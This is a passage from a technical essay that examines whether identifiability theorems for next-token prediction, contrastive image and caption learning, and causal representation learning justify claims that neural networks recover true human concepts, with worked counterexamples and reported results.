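
log [p(easy|s)/p(easiest|s)] = β · log [p(lucky|s)/p(luckiest|s)].

The geometry is therefore a restatement of a regularity in the predictions, which is why it carries over from one network to another. The mathematics doesn't require the words to mean anything. Marconato and colleagues point out that the differences between four random strings could also be parallel.

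The theorem explains why a linear pattern found in one model should appear in its equivalents, but it doesn't explain why the pattern arises or determine whether a given property holds in all the networks or in none. Marconato and colleagues also find it puzzling that researchers often see parallel differences in plots of the main directions in which the vectors vary. Any large arbitrary components outside M and N would dominate these plots and hide the pattern. Either real models happen to be diverse, or something about the architecture or training keeps the arbitrary components small.

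### Agreement without concepts

All of these results are about statistical identifiability, because they relate one network to another and contain no latent factors.

The theorem applies even to text that has no meaning. For example, a program could assign every token two lists of 4,000 random numbers, then draw each token from a softmax over the dot products between the previous token's first list and each candidate's second list. The text would be gibberish, with no topic, tense or sentiment, but two networks of width 4,000 that match its next-token probabilities exactly would still have linearly related embeddings. Such agreement between networks trained on English is consistent with their having learned human concepts, but the theorem predicts the same agreement between networks trained on gibberish.

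The theorem doesn't identify individual coordinates either. Nelson and colleagues show that running independent component analysis on the embeddings can determine the axes up to order and sign, if the method has a clear optimum. Separate training runs would then produce the same coordinates up to those differences, though the coordinates need not match human concepts.

Even statistical identifiability needs a further assumption, that the network can represent the true distribution exactly. The theorem applies to models that make the same predictions, but the definition covers all optimal training runs, and this assumption ensures that those runs do. Marconato and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the assumption. A fixed width limits which distributions a network can express, and a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, although some sequences never occur in real text. If a token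 never follows a certain context, the loss keeps falling as the token's score goes to minus infinity, so no optimum exists.

Nelson and colleagues try to avoid assuming an exact match. They assume that any token might follow any context, and that for each context there is a unique closest distribution, which the network can reach. But they hold the unembeddings fixed when finding the closest distribution, whereas a language model learns both embeddings and unembeddings. When both are learned, networks with different predictions can fit equally well. Suppose there are three contexts and three tokens, and each context is followed by its own token 80% of the time and by each of the others 10% of the time. Matching these probabilities takes two dimensions. A network of width one has to treat the contexts unequally, for instance by putting the first two at opposite ends of a line and the third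 in the middle. By symmetry, swapping the roles of the second and third contexts, and of their tokens, gives an equally good network with different predictions, and no linear map connects its embeddings to the first network's. Real text is not this symmetrical, so exact ties may be rare, but the theorem doesn't exclude them.

### A theorem that does mention concepts

Liu and colleagues try to close the gap between agreement and truth. In their model, a list of discrete concepts, c, generates the text. The concepts may influence one another in any way, and 20 yes-or-no concepts give c 2²⁰ configurations, or about a million. The context and the next token are independent given c, so c has to include much more than topic and sentiment. For example, if an article repeats a phone number, c must contain the number.

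Their result follows from Bayes' rule. For any configuration c,

log p(y|x) = log p(c|x) + log p(y|c) − log p(c|x,y).

Average this over configurations with weights p(c|y), do the same for the reference token y₀ with weights p(c|y₀), and subtract. Then

(g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x) = Σ [p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)] log p(c|x) + constant − R(x),

where the sum runs over all configurations. The sum is the concept term. The remainder R(x) is the average of log p(c|x,y) with weights p(c|y), minus the average of log p(c|x,y₀) with weights p(c|y₀). Stacking d such equations and inverting the matrix of unembedding differences gives

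f(x) = A[log p(c|x)] + b − (a linear map of the remainders).

If the remainders vanish, the embedding is a linear function of the log-probabilities of all the configurations. Liu and colleagues use four conditions to make them vanish:

- The diversity condition holds for the unembeddings.
- The context and next token together almost determine the concepts. Write ε for the probability of all configurations other than the likeliest one, given both; ε must approach zero.
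- The total-variation condition holds: for each of the d chosen tokens, the total variation distance between p(c|y) and p(c|y₀) is much smaller than 1/|log ε|.
- The coverage condition holds: for every configuration, log p(c|x,y) and log p(c|x,y₀) differ by at most δ, which must also approach zero.

Even if the remainders vanished, A would have 4,000 rows and a million columns in the example above, so it couldn't be inverted. Recovering individual concepts would take further assumptions. Liu and colleagues add the assumption that the context alone almost determines all the concepts.

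### The total-variation condition on ordinary words

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. If two tokens' distributions differ on a single concept, the distance between their full distributions is at least as large as that difference. The distance between the full distributions must be well below 0.22 for ε = 0.01, and well below 0.07 for ε = 0.000001.

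Ordinary words are far from meeting the condition. If the concepts include language, "the" makes English nearly certain and "und" makes German nearly certain, so the distance is close to 1. "Was" and "is" differ in tense, "goal" and "senate" in topic, and "film" and "films" in number. Liu and colleagues defend the condition by noting that each concept can produce many different tokens. That would help with "goal" and "referee", which both suggest sport. But the condition must hold for 4,000 tokens, all compared with the same reference token. Even if they were chosen carefully from a vocabulary of 50,000, they would have to match in language, tense, number, topic and part of speech, since grammar affects the next token and so belongs in c.

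Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify, so they checked it indirectly. They trained 27 linear probes for concepts such as plural nouns and rescaled the outputs to add up to 1, as a stand-in for the distribution over c. The distances range from 0.08 to 0.29, but they are between concepts, not tokens. They also used 0.75 in place of ε, although the theorem needs ε to be near zero. Multiplying the distances by |log 0.75| gives small numbers, at most 0.09. With ε = 0.01, the same distances would give 0.35 to 1.35.

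### The same condition removes the signal

The coefficients of the concept term are the differences p(c|y) − p(c|y₀), which the total-variation condition requires to be small. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that the condition therefore shrinks the concept term along with the remainder.

Liu and colleagues split the remainder into two parts. The first is Σ [p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)] log p(c|x,y), and they bound it by roughly twice the total variation distance times |log ε|. By Bayes' rule, log p(c|x,y) equals log p(c|x) + log p(y|c) − log p(y|x). The last of these is the same for every configuration, and the differences p(c|y) − p(c|y₀) add up to zero, so it drops out. The middle one contributes a number that doesn't depend on the context. What is left is

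Σ [p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)] log p(c|x) + constant,

which is the concept term itself. Any condition that pushes this part of the remainder to zero therefore makes the concept term the same for every context.

The second part is Σ p(c|y₀)[log p(c|x,y) − log p(c|x,y₀)]. The same substitution turns it into a constant minus log [p(y|x)/p(y₀|x)], which is the quantity the model is trained to predict. If the coverage condition keeps this part below δ, the log-ratio can vary by at most 2δ between contexts. With δ = 0.1, the probability of "Paris" relative to the reference token could be at most about 22% higher in one context than in another. For fixed unembeddings, embeddings in the theorem's limit would not depend on the context. Shrinking the unembeddings would not help, because the same inverse matrix multiplies both the concept term and the remainder.

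Suppose, for example, that the only concept is whether a text is positive or negative, and that both are equally common. If 90% of the uses of "great" and 10% of the uses of "awful" are in positive texts, the total variation distance is 0.8. If the shares for "film" and "movie" are 51% and 49%, the distance is 0.02. Suppose also that the words in each pair are equally frequent. The constant is then zero, so if the remainder were negligible, the log-ratio would equal the concept term.

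| Probability that the context is positive | "great" vs "awful": log-ratio | "great" vs "awful": concept term | "film" vs "movie": log-ratio | "film" vs "movie": concept term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.52 | 1.76 | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| 0.99 | 2.11 | 3.68 | 0.039 | 0.092 |
| 0.999 | 2.19 | 5.53 | 0.040 | 0.138 |

As the context becomes more certain, which is the limit the theorem requires, the concept term grows without bound while the log-ratio levels off. Switching to "film" and "movie" reduces the error in the last row from 3.3 to 0.1, but it also shrinks the concept term, and the error rises from 60% to 71% of that term.

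Liu and colleagues also state an exact version for ε = 0, but it fails unless the token alone determines the concepts. Their proof sets the remainder to zero because the true configuration has probability 1, and log 1 is 0. But the averages in the remainder also include the other configurations that the token allows, which have probability 0 and so a logarithm of minus infinity.

Language models may still represent concepts linearly. In the example, the log-ratio of "great" to "awful" rises with the probability that the text is positive, so the direction g(great) − g(awful) ranks contexts by sentiment. This works because the two words differ sharply on the concept, and the total-variation condition forbids such a difference. The theorem still doesn't establish the link from embeddings to true concepts that premise 3 of the argument needs.

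### Earlier layers

The theorems discussed so far concern only the last layer. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers often find concepts in a network's middle layers, and that some of them fade or change before the output. Nelson and colleagues have a theorem for the middle layers.

Let m(x) be the representation at a middle layer and t the map that the remaining layers compute, so that the output is t(m(x)). The map t must be smooth, injective, and locally bi-Lipschitz with constant 1+L, which means that it changes the distance between nearby points by a factor between 1/(1+L) and 1+L. The representations must also fill a convex region.

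Suppose every optimal run gives the same output. One can then get from one run's middle layer to another's by going forward through t and back through the second run's t′. The round trip changes distances by a factor of at most (1+L)². A known result on maps that nearly preserve distances then implies that some rigid transformation matches the two middle layers to within

c_D · √(2L + L²) · Δ,

where Δ is the diameter of the region and c_D depends only on its dimension D. With L = 0 the match is exact.

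For GPT-style models, Nelson and colleagues take the last embedding as the output. But optimal runs share that embedding only up to a linear map, which can distort distances. If t is the identity, L is 0 and the theorem would guarantee a rigid match between middle layers. The middle layer is then the last layer, though, and the earlier example with the 45-degree angle rules out a rigid match there. The argument can be repaired by using the log-probability ratios as the output, since these are the same in every run with equal predictions. The unembedding matrix then becomes part of t, so it must nearly preserve distances too.

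A model with a limited context length can receive only finitely many texts, so its representations are isolated points and cannot fill a convex region. The theorem fits images better because they can vary continuously.

The size of the constant c_D matters most. Nelson and colleagues give c₃ ≈ 18.8, so in three dimensions L must be below about 0.0014 for the error bound to be smaller than the region's diameter. They suggest that common training techniques, such as weight decay and residual connections, push networks towards preserving distances. But even if t stretched or shrank every direction by at most 10%, which would be remarkably even for a stack of layers, their formula would give a bi-Lipschitz constant of 1.1/0.9 ≈ 1.22 and an error bound of about 13 times the diameter. The formula they cite for c_D implies that it exceeds 80,000 by 20 dimensions, and the middle layers of large language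 models have thousands of dimensions.

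## Multiple views: augmented images, captions and translations

Theorems about views relate a network to the factors behind the data, whereas the theorems on next-token prediction mostly relate one network to another. Many image models learn from pairs of views, such as two crops of one photograph, so their training objective uses the extra structure in the data, as premise 3 requires.

The usual method is contrastive learning. A developer makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it at random and distorting its colours. Researchers call these alterations augmentations. The network computes a representation of each copy, scaled to length 1. For a copy x, its partner x̃ and M copies of other photographs, x₁ to x_M, the standard loss, InfoNCE, is

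−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) / (exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) + Σ exp(f(x)·f(xₘ)/τ)) ].

This is the cross-entropy loss for picking the partner out of M+1 candidates. The constant τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near candidates from distant ones.

### Recovering the factors up to a rotation

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that a network can recover the true factors this way. They make three assumptions about the data:

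- The latent factors z form a point on a sphere, and every point is equally likely.
- The partner's factors z̃ scatter around z equally in all directions, with a density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). A larger κ means a tighter scatter.
- The same mixing function g produces both views, and no two settings of the factors give the same image.

Write h(z) = f(g(z)) for the representation as a function of the true factors. The proof has three steps.

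1. As M grows, the loss approaches, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and the one the network implies. The network's distribution is proportional to exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ).
2. The cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions match. If the representation has the right scale for τ, then h(z)·h(z̃)/τ = κ z·z̃ for every pair.
3. The network therefore preserves dot products up to a constant, and with them all angles. On a sphere, only rotations and reflections do this.

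Pairs help identify the factors because two images are likely to be paired exactly when their factors are close. A representation that distorted the distances between factors would therefore predict the wrong pairs. A rotation preserves all distances, so a single coordinate of the representation may still mix position with lighting.

Zimmermann and colleagues also prove results for factors that fill a box instead of a sphere. If most factors barely change between partners while a few change a lot, and the loss uses a measure of distance that matches this pattern, the network recovers single factors up to order, sign and scale. Video may supply such pairs. On outlines of pedestrians from driving footage, with frames about 0.05 seconds apart as partners, a loss of this kind reached an MCC of 0.77, against 0.58 for a loss that assumed equal scatter in all directions. Still photographs have no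 next frame, so developers rely on augmentations.

### Real augmentations do not scatter equally

Crops and colour distortion don't fit the assumption that augmentation scatters the factors equally in all directions. Cropping a photograph to a tenth of its area can drastically change a dog's position and size in the image, but the breed stays the same. Colour distortion changes the dog's hue without moving it. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic in their 2025 position paper because it can't describe heavy crops, which are crucial to the method's success.

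Developers choose augmentations to improve performance on tasks such as classification. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Wen and Wang, 2025) bounds the error of a classifier that uses the learned representation. The bound grows with the distance between the closest views of different images in the same class, and with the distance between the furthest-apart views of one image. Stronger augmentation reduces the first distance and increases the second, so the best strength for classification is a compromise, which need not make the scatter equal.

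The other assumptions are doubtful too. Photographs cluster by subject, whereas the theorem assumes that the underlying factors are spread evenly over a sphere. In simulations, Zimmermann and colleagues found that recovery of the factors was robust to moderate clustering but fell sharply once the factors as a whole were more concentrated than the partners around each point, at which point an image's partner is no more similar to it than a random image is.

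Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the theory on 250,000 rendered scenes with ten known factors, such as the object's position and the colour of the spotlight. They scored recovery with R², the share of the variation in the true factors that a linear function of the representation explains. When the loss matched the way they had chosen the pairs, R² was 96.7%. The standard loss, which puts representations on a sphere although these factors fill a box, reached 65.7% on the same kind of pairs and 45.5% when ordinary augmentations were used instead. They conclude that the method recovers the factors even when the assumptions fail badly. Their simulations with ten factors support this conclusion, since R² stayed above 98% under many mismatches, but the two lower scores on rendered images don't support it.

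### Factors that vary by different amounts

In *InfoNCE*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that all factors vary equally between views. Each factor gets its own concentration λᵢ, and the partner's density is proportional to exp(−Σ λᵢ(z̃ᵢ − zᵢ)²). A factor with a large λᵢ barely changes between views. Their loss, AnInfoNCE, compares representations by a weighted distance of the same form, with weights learned during training. At the optimum, the network recovers the factors up to rotations within each group that shares the same λ. A factor with a unique λ forms its own group, so unequal variation, which violated the earlier theorem's assumption, now helps to separate single factors.

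The ordinary loss does badly on such data. In a simulation with five factors that changed a lot between views and five that changed less, it recovered almost nothing about the first five (R² near 0), while AnInfoNCE recovered both groups. Rusak and colleagues then generated images of handwritten digits with a small generative model, using ten concentrations spread between 5 and 50. On these images, AnInfoNCE reached an R² of 99.7%, compared with 77.4% for the ordinary loss.

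The true factors behind photographs are unknown, so the researchers measured how accurately a linear classifier could detect the augmentations from the representation. Accuracy well above the 50% expected from guessing suggests that the network has kept factors such as brightness and hue.

| Images and layer | Loss | Accuracy on object classes | Average accuracy on augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|
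| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), earlier layer | InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, earlier layer | AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet, earlier layer | InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet, earlier layer | AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet, final layer | InfoNCE | 57.7% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet, final layer | AnInfoNCE | 26.7% | 57.1% |

The theorem covers only the final layer, which practitioners usually discard after training because an earlier layer works better. At that layer, AnInfoNCE detects augmentations slightly better on ImageNet but loses more than half of the classification accuracy.

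Rusak and colleagues traced this trade-off to the augmentations. When they made views of the digits by changing the true factors, R² was perfect and the trade-off disappeared. With crops and blurring, AnInfoNCE reached an R² of only 0.44, against 0.34 for the ordinary loss, and classified slightly worse. On rendered scenes, using one augmentation at a time also removed the trade-off. But on CIFAR-10, training with colour changes alone cut the ordinary loss's classification accuracy from 90.9% to 48.6%, so developers can't simply stop combining augmentations.

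It remains unclear why combined augmentations cause the trade-off. The researchers suspect that one concentration per factor can't describe two augmentations at once. They also found that the partners of an augmented digit can fall into two separate clusters in the space of factors, a case that no theorem they know of covers. These theorems also don't explain dimensional collapse, in which training leaves some directions of the representation unused.

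### What two views share

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, ask for less and get a weaker guarantee. They divide the latent factors into content, which is identical in both views, and style, which may change. The factors may depend on one another in any way within each part, and content may also influence style. The mixing function must still be smooth and invertible, and every style factor must have some chance of changing between views.

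Their objective makes the representations of two views agree while spreading the representations of all images as evenly as possible over a cube. InfoNCE approaches an objective of this kind as M grows. If the representation has exactly as many coordinates as there are content factors, the optimal network computes an invertible function of the content and nothing else. The proof reuses the construction by Darmois, which turns any smooth data into independent uniform numbers:

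1. Apply the construction to the content. The result is the same for both views and fills the cube evenly, so both parts of the objective can reach their best values together.
2. Every optimal network must therefore reach both best values.
3. If its output depended on a style factor, some pairs that differ in that factor would get different representations, which contradicts step 2.
4. The output depends only on content and fills the cube evenly. A further argument shows that it cannot merge different contents.

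The guarantee covers the content as a block. The invertible function may mix the factors within that block in any nonlinear way, so the guarantee does not ensure that a linear probe can find a particular factor.

Random cropping shows how much can fall outside the block. Suppose a photograph is 100 units wide, with a mug centred at 60 and a spoon at 80. One crop keeps the strip from 40 to 90, another keeps 20 to 100, and the software stretches each back to a width of 100.

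| | Original | Crop from 40 to 90 | Crop from 20 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the mug | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Width of the mug | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Centre of the spoon | 80 | 80 | 75 |
| Width of the spoon | 10 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Mug's width divided by spoon's width | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mug's position and size differ between the two crops, so they are style, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network keeps them. The mug's colour is content unless the developer adds colour distortion. The ratio of the two widths is also content, because a crop stretches everything in it by the same factor. A human might list position and size among the concepts in this picture, but the guaranteed block instead contains relations between sizes, possibly mixed with everything else that the crops share.

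A crop from 0 to 45 contains none of the mug, so the two views no longer share even the kind of object. The assumption that each view determines its own factors also fails.

### Tests with crops and colours

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested augmentations on rendered scenes with seven kinds of object. Both views always show the same object, so its class should be content. The table gives accuracy for class and R² for the other factors, which a nonlinear method predicted from the representation.

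| Augmentation | Object class | Object position | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

Training with crops alone removed information about position, as the theorem predicts, but it also reduced class accuracy to chance. Adding colour distortion raised that accuracy to 1.00. Distorting colours can't add information about shape to a crop, so the crops must already have contained enough to recognise the object. With crops alone, the network matched views by their background colour without using the object, although a perfect optimum would keep all the information the views share.

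The result for position is the opposite. The combination includes crops, so position should be style, yet a predictor could still recover it from the representation with an R² of 0.69. One likely reason is that the representation had more coordinates than the content needed. The researchers chose eight because they did not know how much content there was, and in simulations they found that spare coordinates store some style.

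A probe can also recover style factors, which the two views do not share, if the shared content factors predict them. In a simulation with five content and five style factors, R² for style rose from 0.07 to 0.80 when the researchers let factors depend on one another and content influence style.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also point out that colour distortion creates colour combinations that the renderer, which varies only hue, cannot produce. The augmented images therefore contain factors that the assumed generating process lacks, and the network may match views by those factors instead of by class.

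### Separating single factors takes more views

Additional views can split the block. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) allows any number of views, each depending on only some of the factors. It shows that, for every set of two or more views, a suitable method recovers as a block the factors that all views in the set share. A single factor becomes identifiable in this way when it is the only factor that some set of views shares.

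In their running example, six factors produce four views:

- View 1 depends on factors 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
- View 2 depends on factors 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6.
- View 3 depends on factors 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6.
- View 4 depends on factors 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6.

Views 1 and 2 share factors 1, 2, 3 and 5. Adding view 3 leaves 1, 2 and 3, and adding view 4 leaves 1 and 2. Every view contains both factor 1 and factor 2, so no overlap can separate them without another view that contains only one of them.

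In general, overlaps isolate every factor if, for any two factors, some view contains the first and lacks the second. As with the classes in the theorem on concepts, 13 views are enough for 1,000 factors if each factor appears in a different set of six. But all 13 views must show the same scene, and each must determine the several hundred factors behind it and leave out the right ones. Web photographs do not come with such views, and it is hard to think of image edits that would produce them.

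The objective would also have to change. Yao and colleagues train one encoder per view and learn which coordinates each set of views shares. Ordinary contrastive learning usually passes all augmented copies through the same network and aligns the whole representation, regardless of which augmentations produced the copies. Yao and colleagues also note that spreading a representation evenly makes its coordinates independent, so they can't equal true factors that depend on one another. Their theorem avoids this problem by applying the even spread to a transformed copy of the representation.

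### Giving every image its own label

DIET is a simpler method that uses classification instead of comparing pairs. It treats every training image as its own class and trains the network to predict which image an augmented copy came from, so the labels carry no meaning. Reizinger and colleagues show that DIET also recovers the factors up to a linear map. The same paper contains their theorem on ordinary classifiers, which assumes that examples are scattered evenly around class centres on a sphere.

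Let vᵢ be the centre of the class to which image i belongs, and wᵢ the vector that the network learns for image i. If the views of an image scatter around vᵢ with concentration κ, and all images are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

log [p(i|x)/p(j|x)] = κ(vᵢ − vⱼ)·z.

The optimal network matches these probabilities, so the left side also equals β(wᵢ − wⱼ)·f(x), where β is a learned scale. If the centres are spread out enough, d such equations determine z as a linear function of f(x). Roeder and colleagues use the same argument to show that two networks agree up to a linear map. Here the true generating process replaces the second network, so the assumptions about that process allow the argument to show that the network recovers z up to a linear map.

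Under those assumptions, all images of a class have the same centre, so a crop of one cat photograph is equally likely to have come from any other cat photograph. If a class has 100 images, no network can give the right one a probability above 1/100. On real photographs, a network could do much better by recognising a particular sofa or pattern of fur. Treating each image as its own class avoids this problem, but the theorem then requires the views of each image to scatter equally in all directions around it, and heavy crops do not scatter this way.

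In simulations with ordinary class labels, R² was 99.8% with five factors, 97.2% with ten and 82.1% with twenty. R² was 65.5% when five factors were packed tightly around their class centres. Image models in use have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the drop in R² as factors are added matters more than the high score at five.

Reizinger and colleagues also tested real photographs from ImageNet-X, in which human annotators marked factors such as whether an object is unusually dark. Linear classifiers could predict most of these factors better than chance from the representations of two standard networks. But both networks were trained on ordinary class labels, so the experiment did not test training on image indices. The researchers acknowledge that the annotated factors are probably not the true ones, and some could also be predicted from raw pixels or an untrained network. Scoring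 above 50% on a yes-or-no question also falls well short of the near-complete linear recovery that the theorem predicts.

A data set with known factors, made up of photographs of objects held by a robotic arm, gives more direct evidence. Linear predictions of an object's two position coordinates correlated with the true values at 0.83 and 0.71 when they used the representation of a network trained only to name the object's category, compared with 0.14 and 0.44 when they used raw pixels. Training on categories makes position much easier to predict linearly, although the recovery is incomplete.

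### What captions leave out

Image–text models such as OpenAI's CLIP also use a contrastive objective that pairs views, in this case a photograph and its caption. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem on content and style to this case. The image and the caption have different mixing functions, and each has its own factors, such as camera noise in the image. As before, the optimal encoders recover the shared content as a block.

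The guarantee therefore covers only what captions convey. The caption "A dog on a beach" omits the dog's position, the direction of the light and the number of people in the background. Rusak and colleagues connect such omissions to known weaknesses of models built on CLIP, which are poor at capturing fine visual detail and at matching attributes to the right objects. These weaknesses are consistent with the theorem but do not confirm it, since they could have other causes.

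Captions also differ in whether they mention details such as the colour of a car. The theorem doesn't allow for such a factor, because content must be identical in both views and each view must determine all the factors that produced it. A caption that omits the colour doesn't determine it. Read strictly, the theorem guarantees only the content that every caption conveys. That may be nothing in a scraped collection, where some captions are just a file name or a photographer's credit. If developers filter out such captions, the kind of object shown might qualify as content.

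The theorem also requires that the factors found only in the image be independent of the content. Captions often omit the lighting in a photograph, but the lighting depends on whether the subject is a beach or a cellar. Both mixing functions must be smooth, invertible maps of continuous factors, whereas captions are strings of discrete words.

### Translations, paraphrases and reports of the same event

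Text also has natural views. A law in English and the same law in German share their legal meaning but differ in wording. Two paraphrases make the same assertion. Two newspaper reports of an election share the candidates and the result, but one may be gloomy and the other cheerful, so sentiment would count as style, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

Languages leave out different things, which could in principle split the block. German marks whether a speaker addresses someone formally, and English mostly does not. English and German pronouns distinguish "he" from "she", but Finnish uses one word for both, although it can mark formal address. Of these two details, German and English share only the person's gender, and German and Finnish share only the formality, unless other words supply the missing one. Both overlaps also contain the rest of the message, so the overlap rule still doesn't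 isolate gender or formality.

Ordinary language-model training doesn't pair such texts. If a law and its translation are in different documents, the model predicts each separately, and no term in the loss compares their representations. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain that pairing became common for images because predicting missing parts of continuous data is hard, whereas a language model can assign a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary.

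Sometimes a text and its translation appear in one document, and the model can use the first to predict the second. Von Kügelgen and colleagues have a theorem for models that learn the joint distribution of two views, but it requires the model to have a fixed set of content variables that both views share and a separate set of style variables. A transformer has no such division. To translate well, it must carry meaning from one language to the other, but it can keep the original wording in the same representation.

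Developers can add a contrastive stage after pretraining that trains the model to match translations or paraphrases. The objective would then use the views, as it does for images. The theorem would still require every pair to share exactly the same content. It would also require smooth, invertible mixing functions, which discrete text does not have.

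## Interventions: whether scraped data contains them

Many human concepts influence one another. People write more formally to a court than to a friend, so audience is one cause of formality. The theorems on views allow such links, but they usually leave the linked factors mixed in a block. Causal representation learning looks for hidden variables and the causal relations between them, and it tries to separate the linked factors with interventions.

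### Why observation alone is not enough

Suppose a text has two factors, how official its audience is (a) and how formal its language is (f). Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and

f = 0.8a + 0.6e.

Here e is a standard Gaussian, independent of a, that stands for everything else that affects formality, such as the writer's habits. A learner that sees only the texts can describe them as well with a and e as with a and f, because the mixing function can compute f from a and e. The factors a and e are independent, but neither is formality, since e measures how much more formal a text is than its audience would suggest. von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, point out that every causal model has a false solution of this kind. Even a learner that observed a and f directly could not tell from these data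 which causes the other.

Now suppose someone assigns each writer a random level of formality, regardless of audience, keeping the mean and variance of formality the same. Formality no longer depends on a. Since e = (f − 0.8a)/0.6, the correlation between a and e is now −0.62. Cutting a factor off from its causes can't make two independent factors dependent, so the experiment rules out the account that uses a and e.

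This is a hard (or perfect) intervention, because it removes all influence of the factor's causes. A soft intervention changes the mechanism but leaves some of that influence in place. For example, a looser style guide might double the effect of writers' habits, so f = 0.8a + 1.2e. This changes only the spread of e and leaves a and e independent, so the false account fits the new data too. von Kügelgen and colleagues assume hard interventions for this reason.

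### Two experiments for every factor

Their main theorem covers any number of factors, as long as the learner knows how many there are. It makes these assumptions:

- The same smooth, invertible mixing function produces every dataset.
- The causal graph has no cycles, and the factors are independent only where the graph implies it.
- For each factor there are two datasets, produced by two different hard interventions on that factor alone.
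- The learner knows which datasets form a pair, but not which factor each pair targets.

The factors are then identifiable up to order and separate rescaling, and the learner also recovers the causal graph.

The pairs isolate single factors in the following way. Let q(f) and q̃(f) be the densities of formality in its two datasets.

1. Every other mechanism is the same in both datasets, so dividing one density of the factors by the other leaves q(f)/q̃(f).
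2. The mixing function distorts both densities equally, so the learner can compute this ratio from the texts.
3. In any other solution that fits, the same ratio depends on only one learned coordinate. If the ratio changes with f almost everywhere, f can't depend on any other coordinate.

With soft interventions, the ratio in step 1 would be q(f|a)/q̃(f|a), which would depend on audience as well as formality. Formality could therefore stay mixed with audience.

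*General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) shows that the learner doesn't need to know which datasets form pairs if it also has a dataset without interventions. A thousand factors would then require 2,001 datasets. The variability condition requires the same number of values of the auxiliary variable, but here 2,000 of the datasets must each come from an experiment on a single factor.

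Experiments that change several factors at once can reduce the number of experiments needed. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove that it is enough for the number of interventions to be proportional to the logarithm of the number of factors, even if the learner doesn't know which factors each one targets. For any two factors, some experiment must change the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. By the same count as for views, 13 experiments could be enough for 1,000 factors, with each one fixing several hundred of them. But the learner also needs data in which the noise behind each factor changes by a different ratio. The causal relations and the mixing must also both be linear, which excludes photographs and texts.

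### Collecting formal texts is not an intervention

Intervening differs from conditioning, which means selecting data in which a factor has a given value. In the example, texts selected for f = 1 have an average audience score of 0.8, but if a researcher makes writers use that level of formality, the average stays at 0.

Searching a real corpus for formal texts is conditioning on style. It returns contracts, court rulings and journal articles, which differ from the rest of the corpus in topic and readership as well as style. Rewriting a holiday letter to a friend in formal language is an intervention, since it changes the style but not the holiday or the friend. Filtering web pages for quality, as developers do, and sorting them by website are also conditioning.

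### What the web offers

Scraped data might still contain interventions that somebody else carried out. We can judge them against the theorem in Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, which uses pairs of observations from before and after an unknown intervention. Each intervention must be hard and change at most one factor directly, and the data must include interventions on every factor. Everything else must stay fixed, apart from the consequences of the change. Brehmer and colleagues tested their method on simple images, including simulated scenes in which a robot arm operates light switches. The comparison with web data below is based on judgement about typical material, not a count.

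Edit histories look most like pairs of samples from before and after an intervention. When a Wikipedia editor replaces a sentence, most of the article stays the same. But Brehmer and colleagues' proof requires the new value of the changed factor to be independent of the old state, and editors usually change a text because of what it already says. For example, they make a passage more neutral because it was too enthusiastic. Editors also often change several factors in one revision, such as when they correct a fact, shorten a paragraph and improve the style.

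Before-and-after photographs of a kitchen renovation differ in the cupboards, but usually also in lighting, tidiness and camera angle. Photographing the same scene with and without flash comes much closer to changing a single factor. Such pairs can help identify lighting, but the theorem also requires pairs for the objects, their positions and every other factor.

Linguists write minimal pairs, such as "the cat sleeps" and "the cats sleep". Changing one cat to several is close to an intervention on number, and the verb changes as a consequence. These pairs are probably the cleanest interventions in web text, but they are rare and mostly concern grammar rather than, for example, the sentiment of a news report.

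A policy change can alter a mechanism for millions of texts at once. In 2017, for example, Twitter raised the maximum length of most posts from 140 to 280 characters. This was a soft intervention, since the length of a post still depended on what its writer had to say. Posts from before and after the change also differ in the events they discuss, so more than one mechanism changed.

Descriptions of controlled experiments differ from all of these because they report interventions without resulting from one. A medical article may say that researchers gave a drug to randomly chosen patients and that the patients' blood pressure fell. The researchers intervened on the patients, but nobody intervened on the article's topic, tone or audience, so for the theorems the article is a passive observation of a text. A table of the patients' measurements would be interventional data about blood pressure,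 but the theorems would apply to the measurements, not to the prose around them.

Models can still learn about causation from such reports. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that agents trained only to imitate an expert could work out causal links that never appeared in their training data, provided they could intervene at test time. Language models could also generalise experimental strategies from a few examples in the prompt that included explanations. These results show what a model can do with information about experiments, but they don't show that its internal coordinates match the factors that generated its training text.

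### Losing track of the experiment

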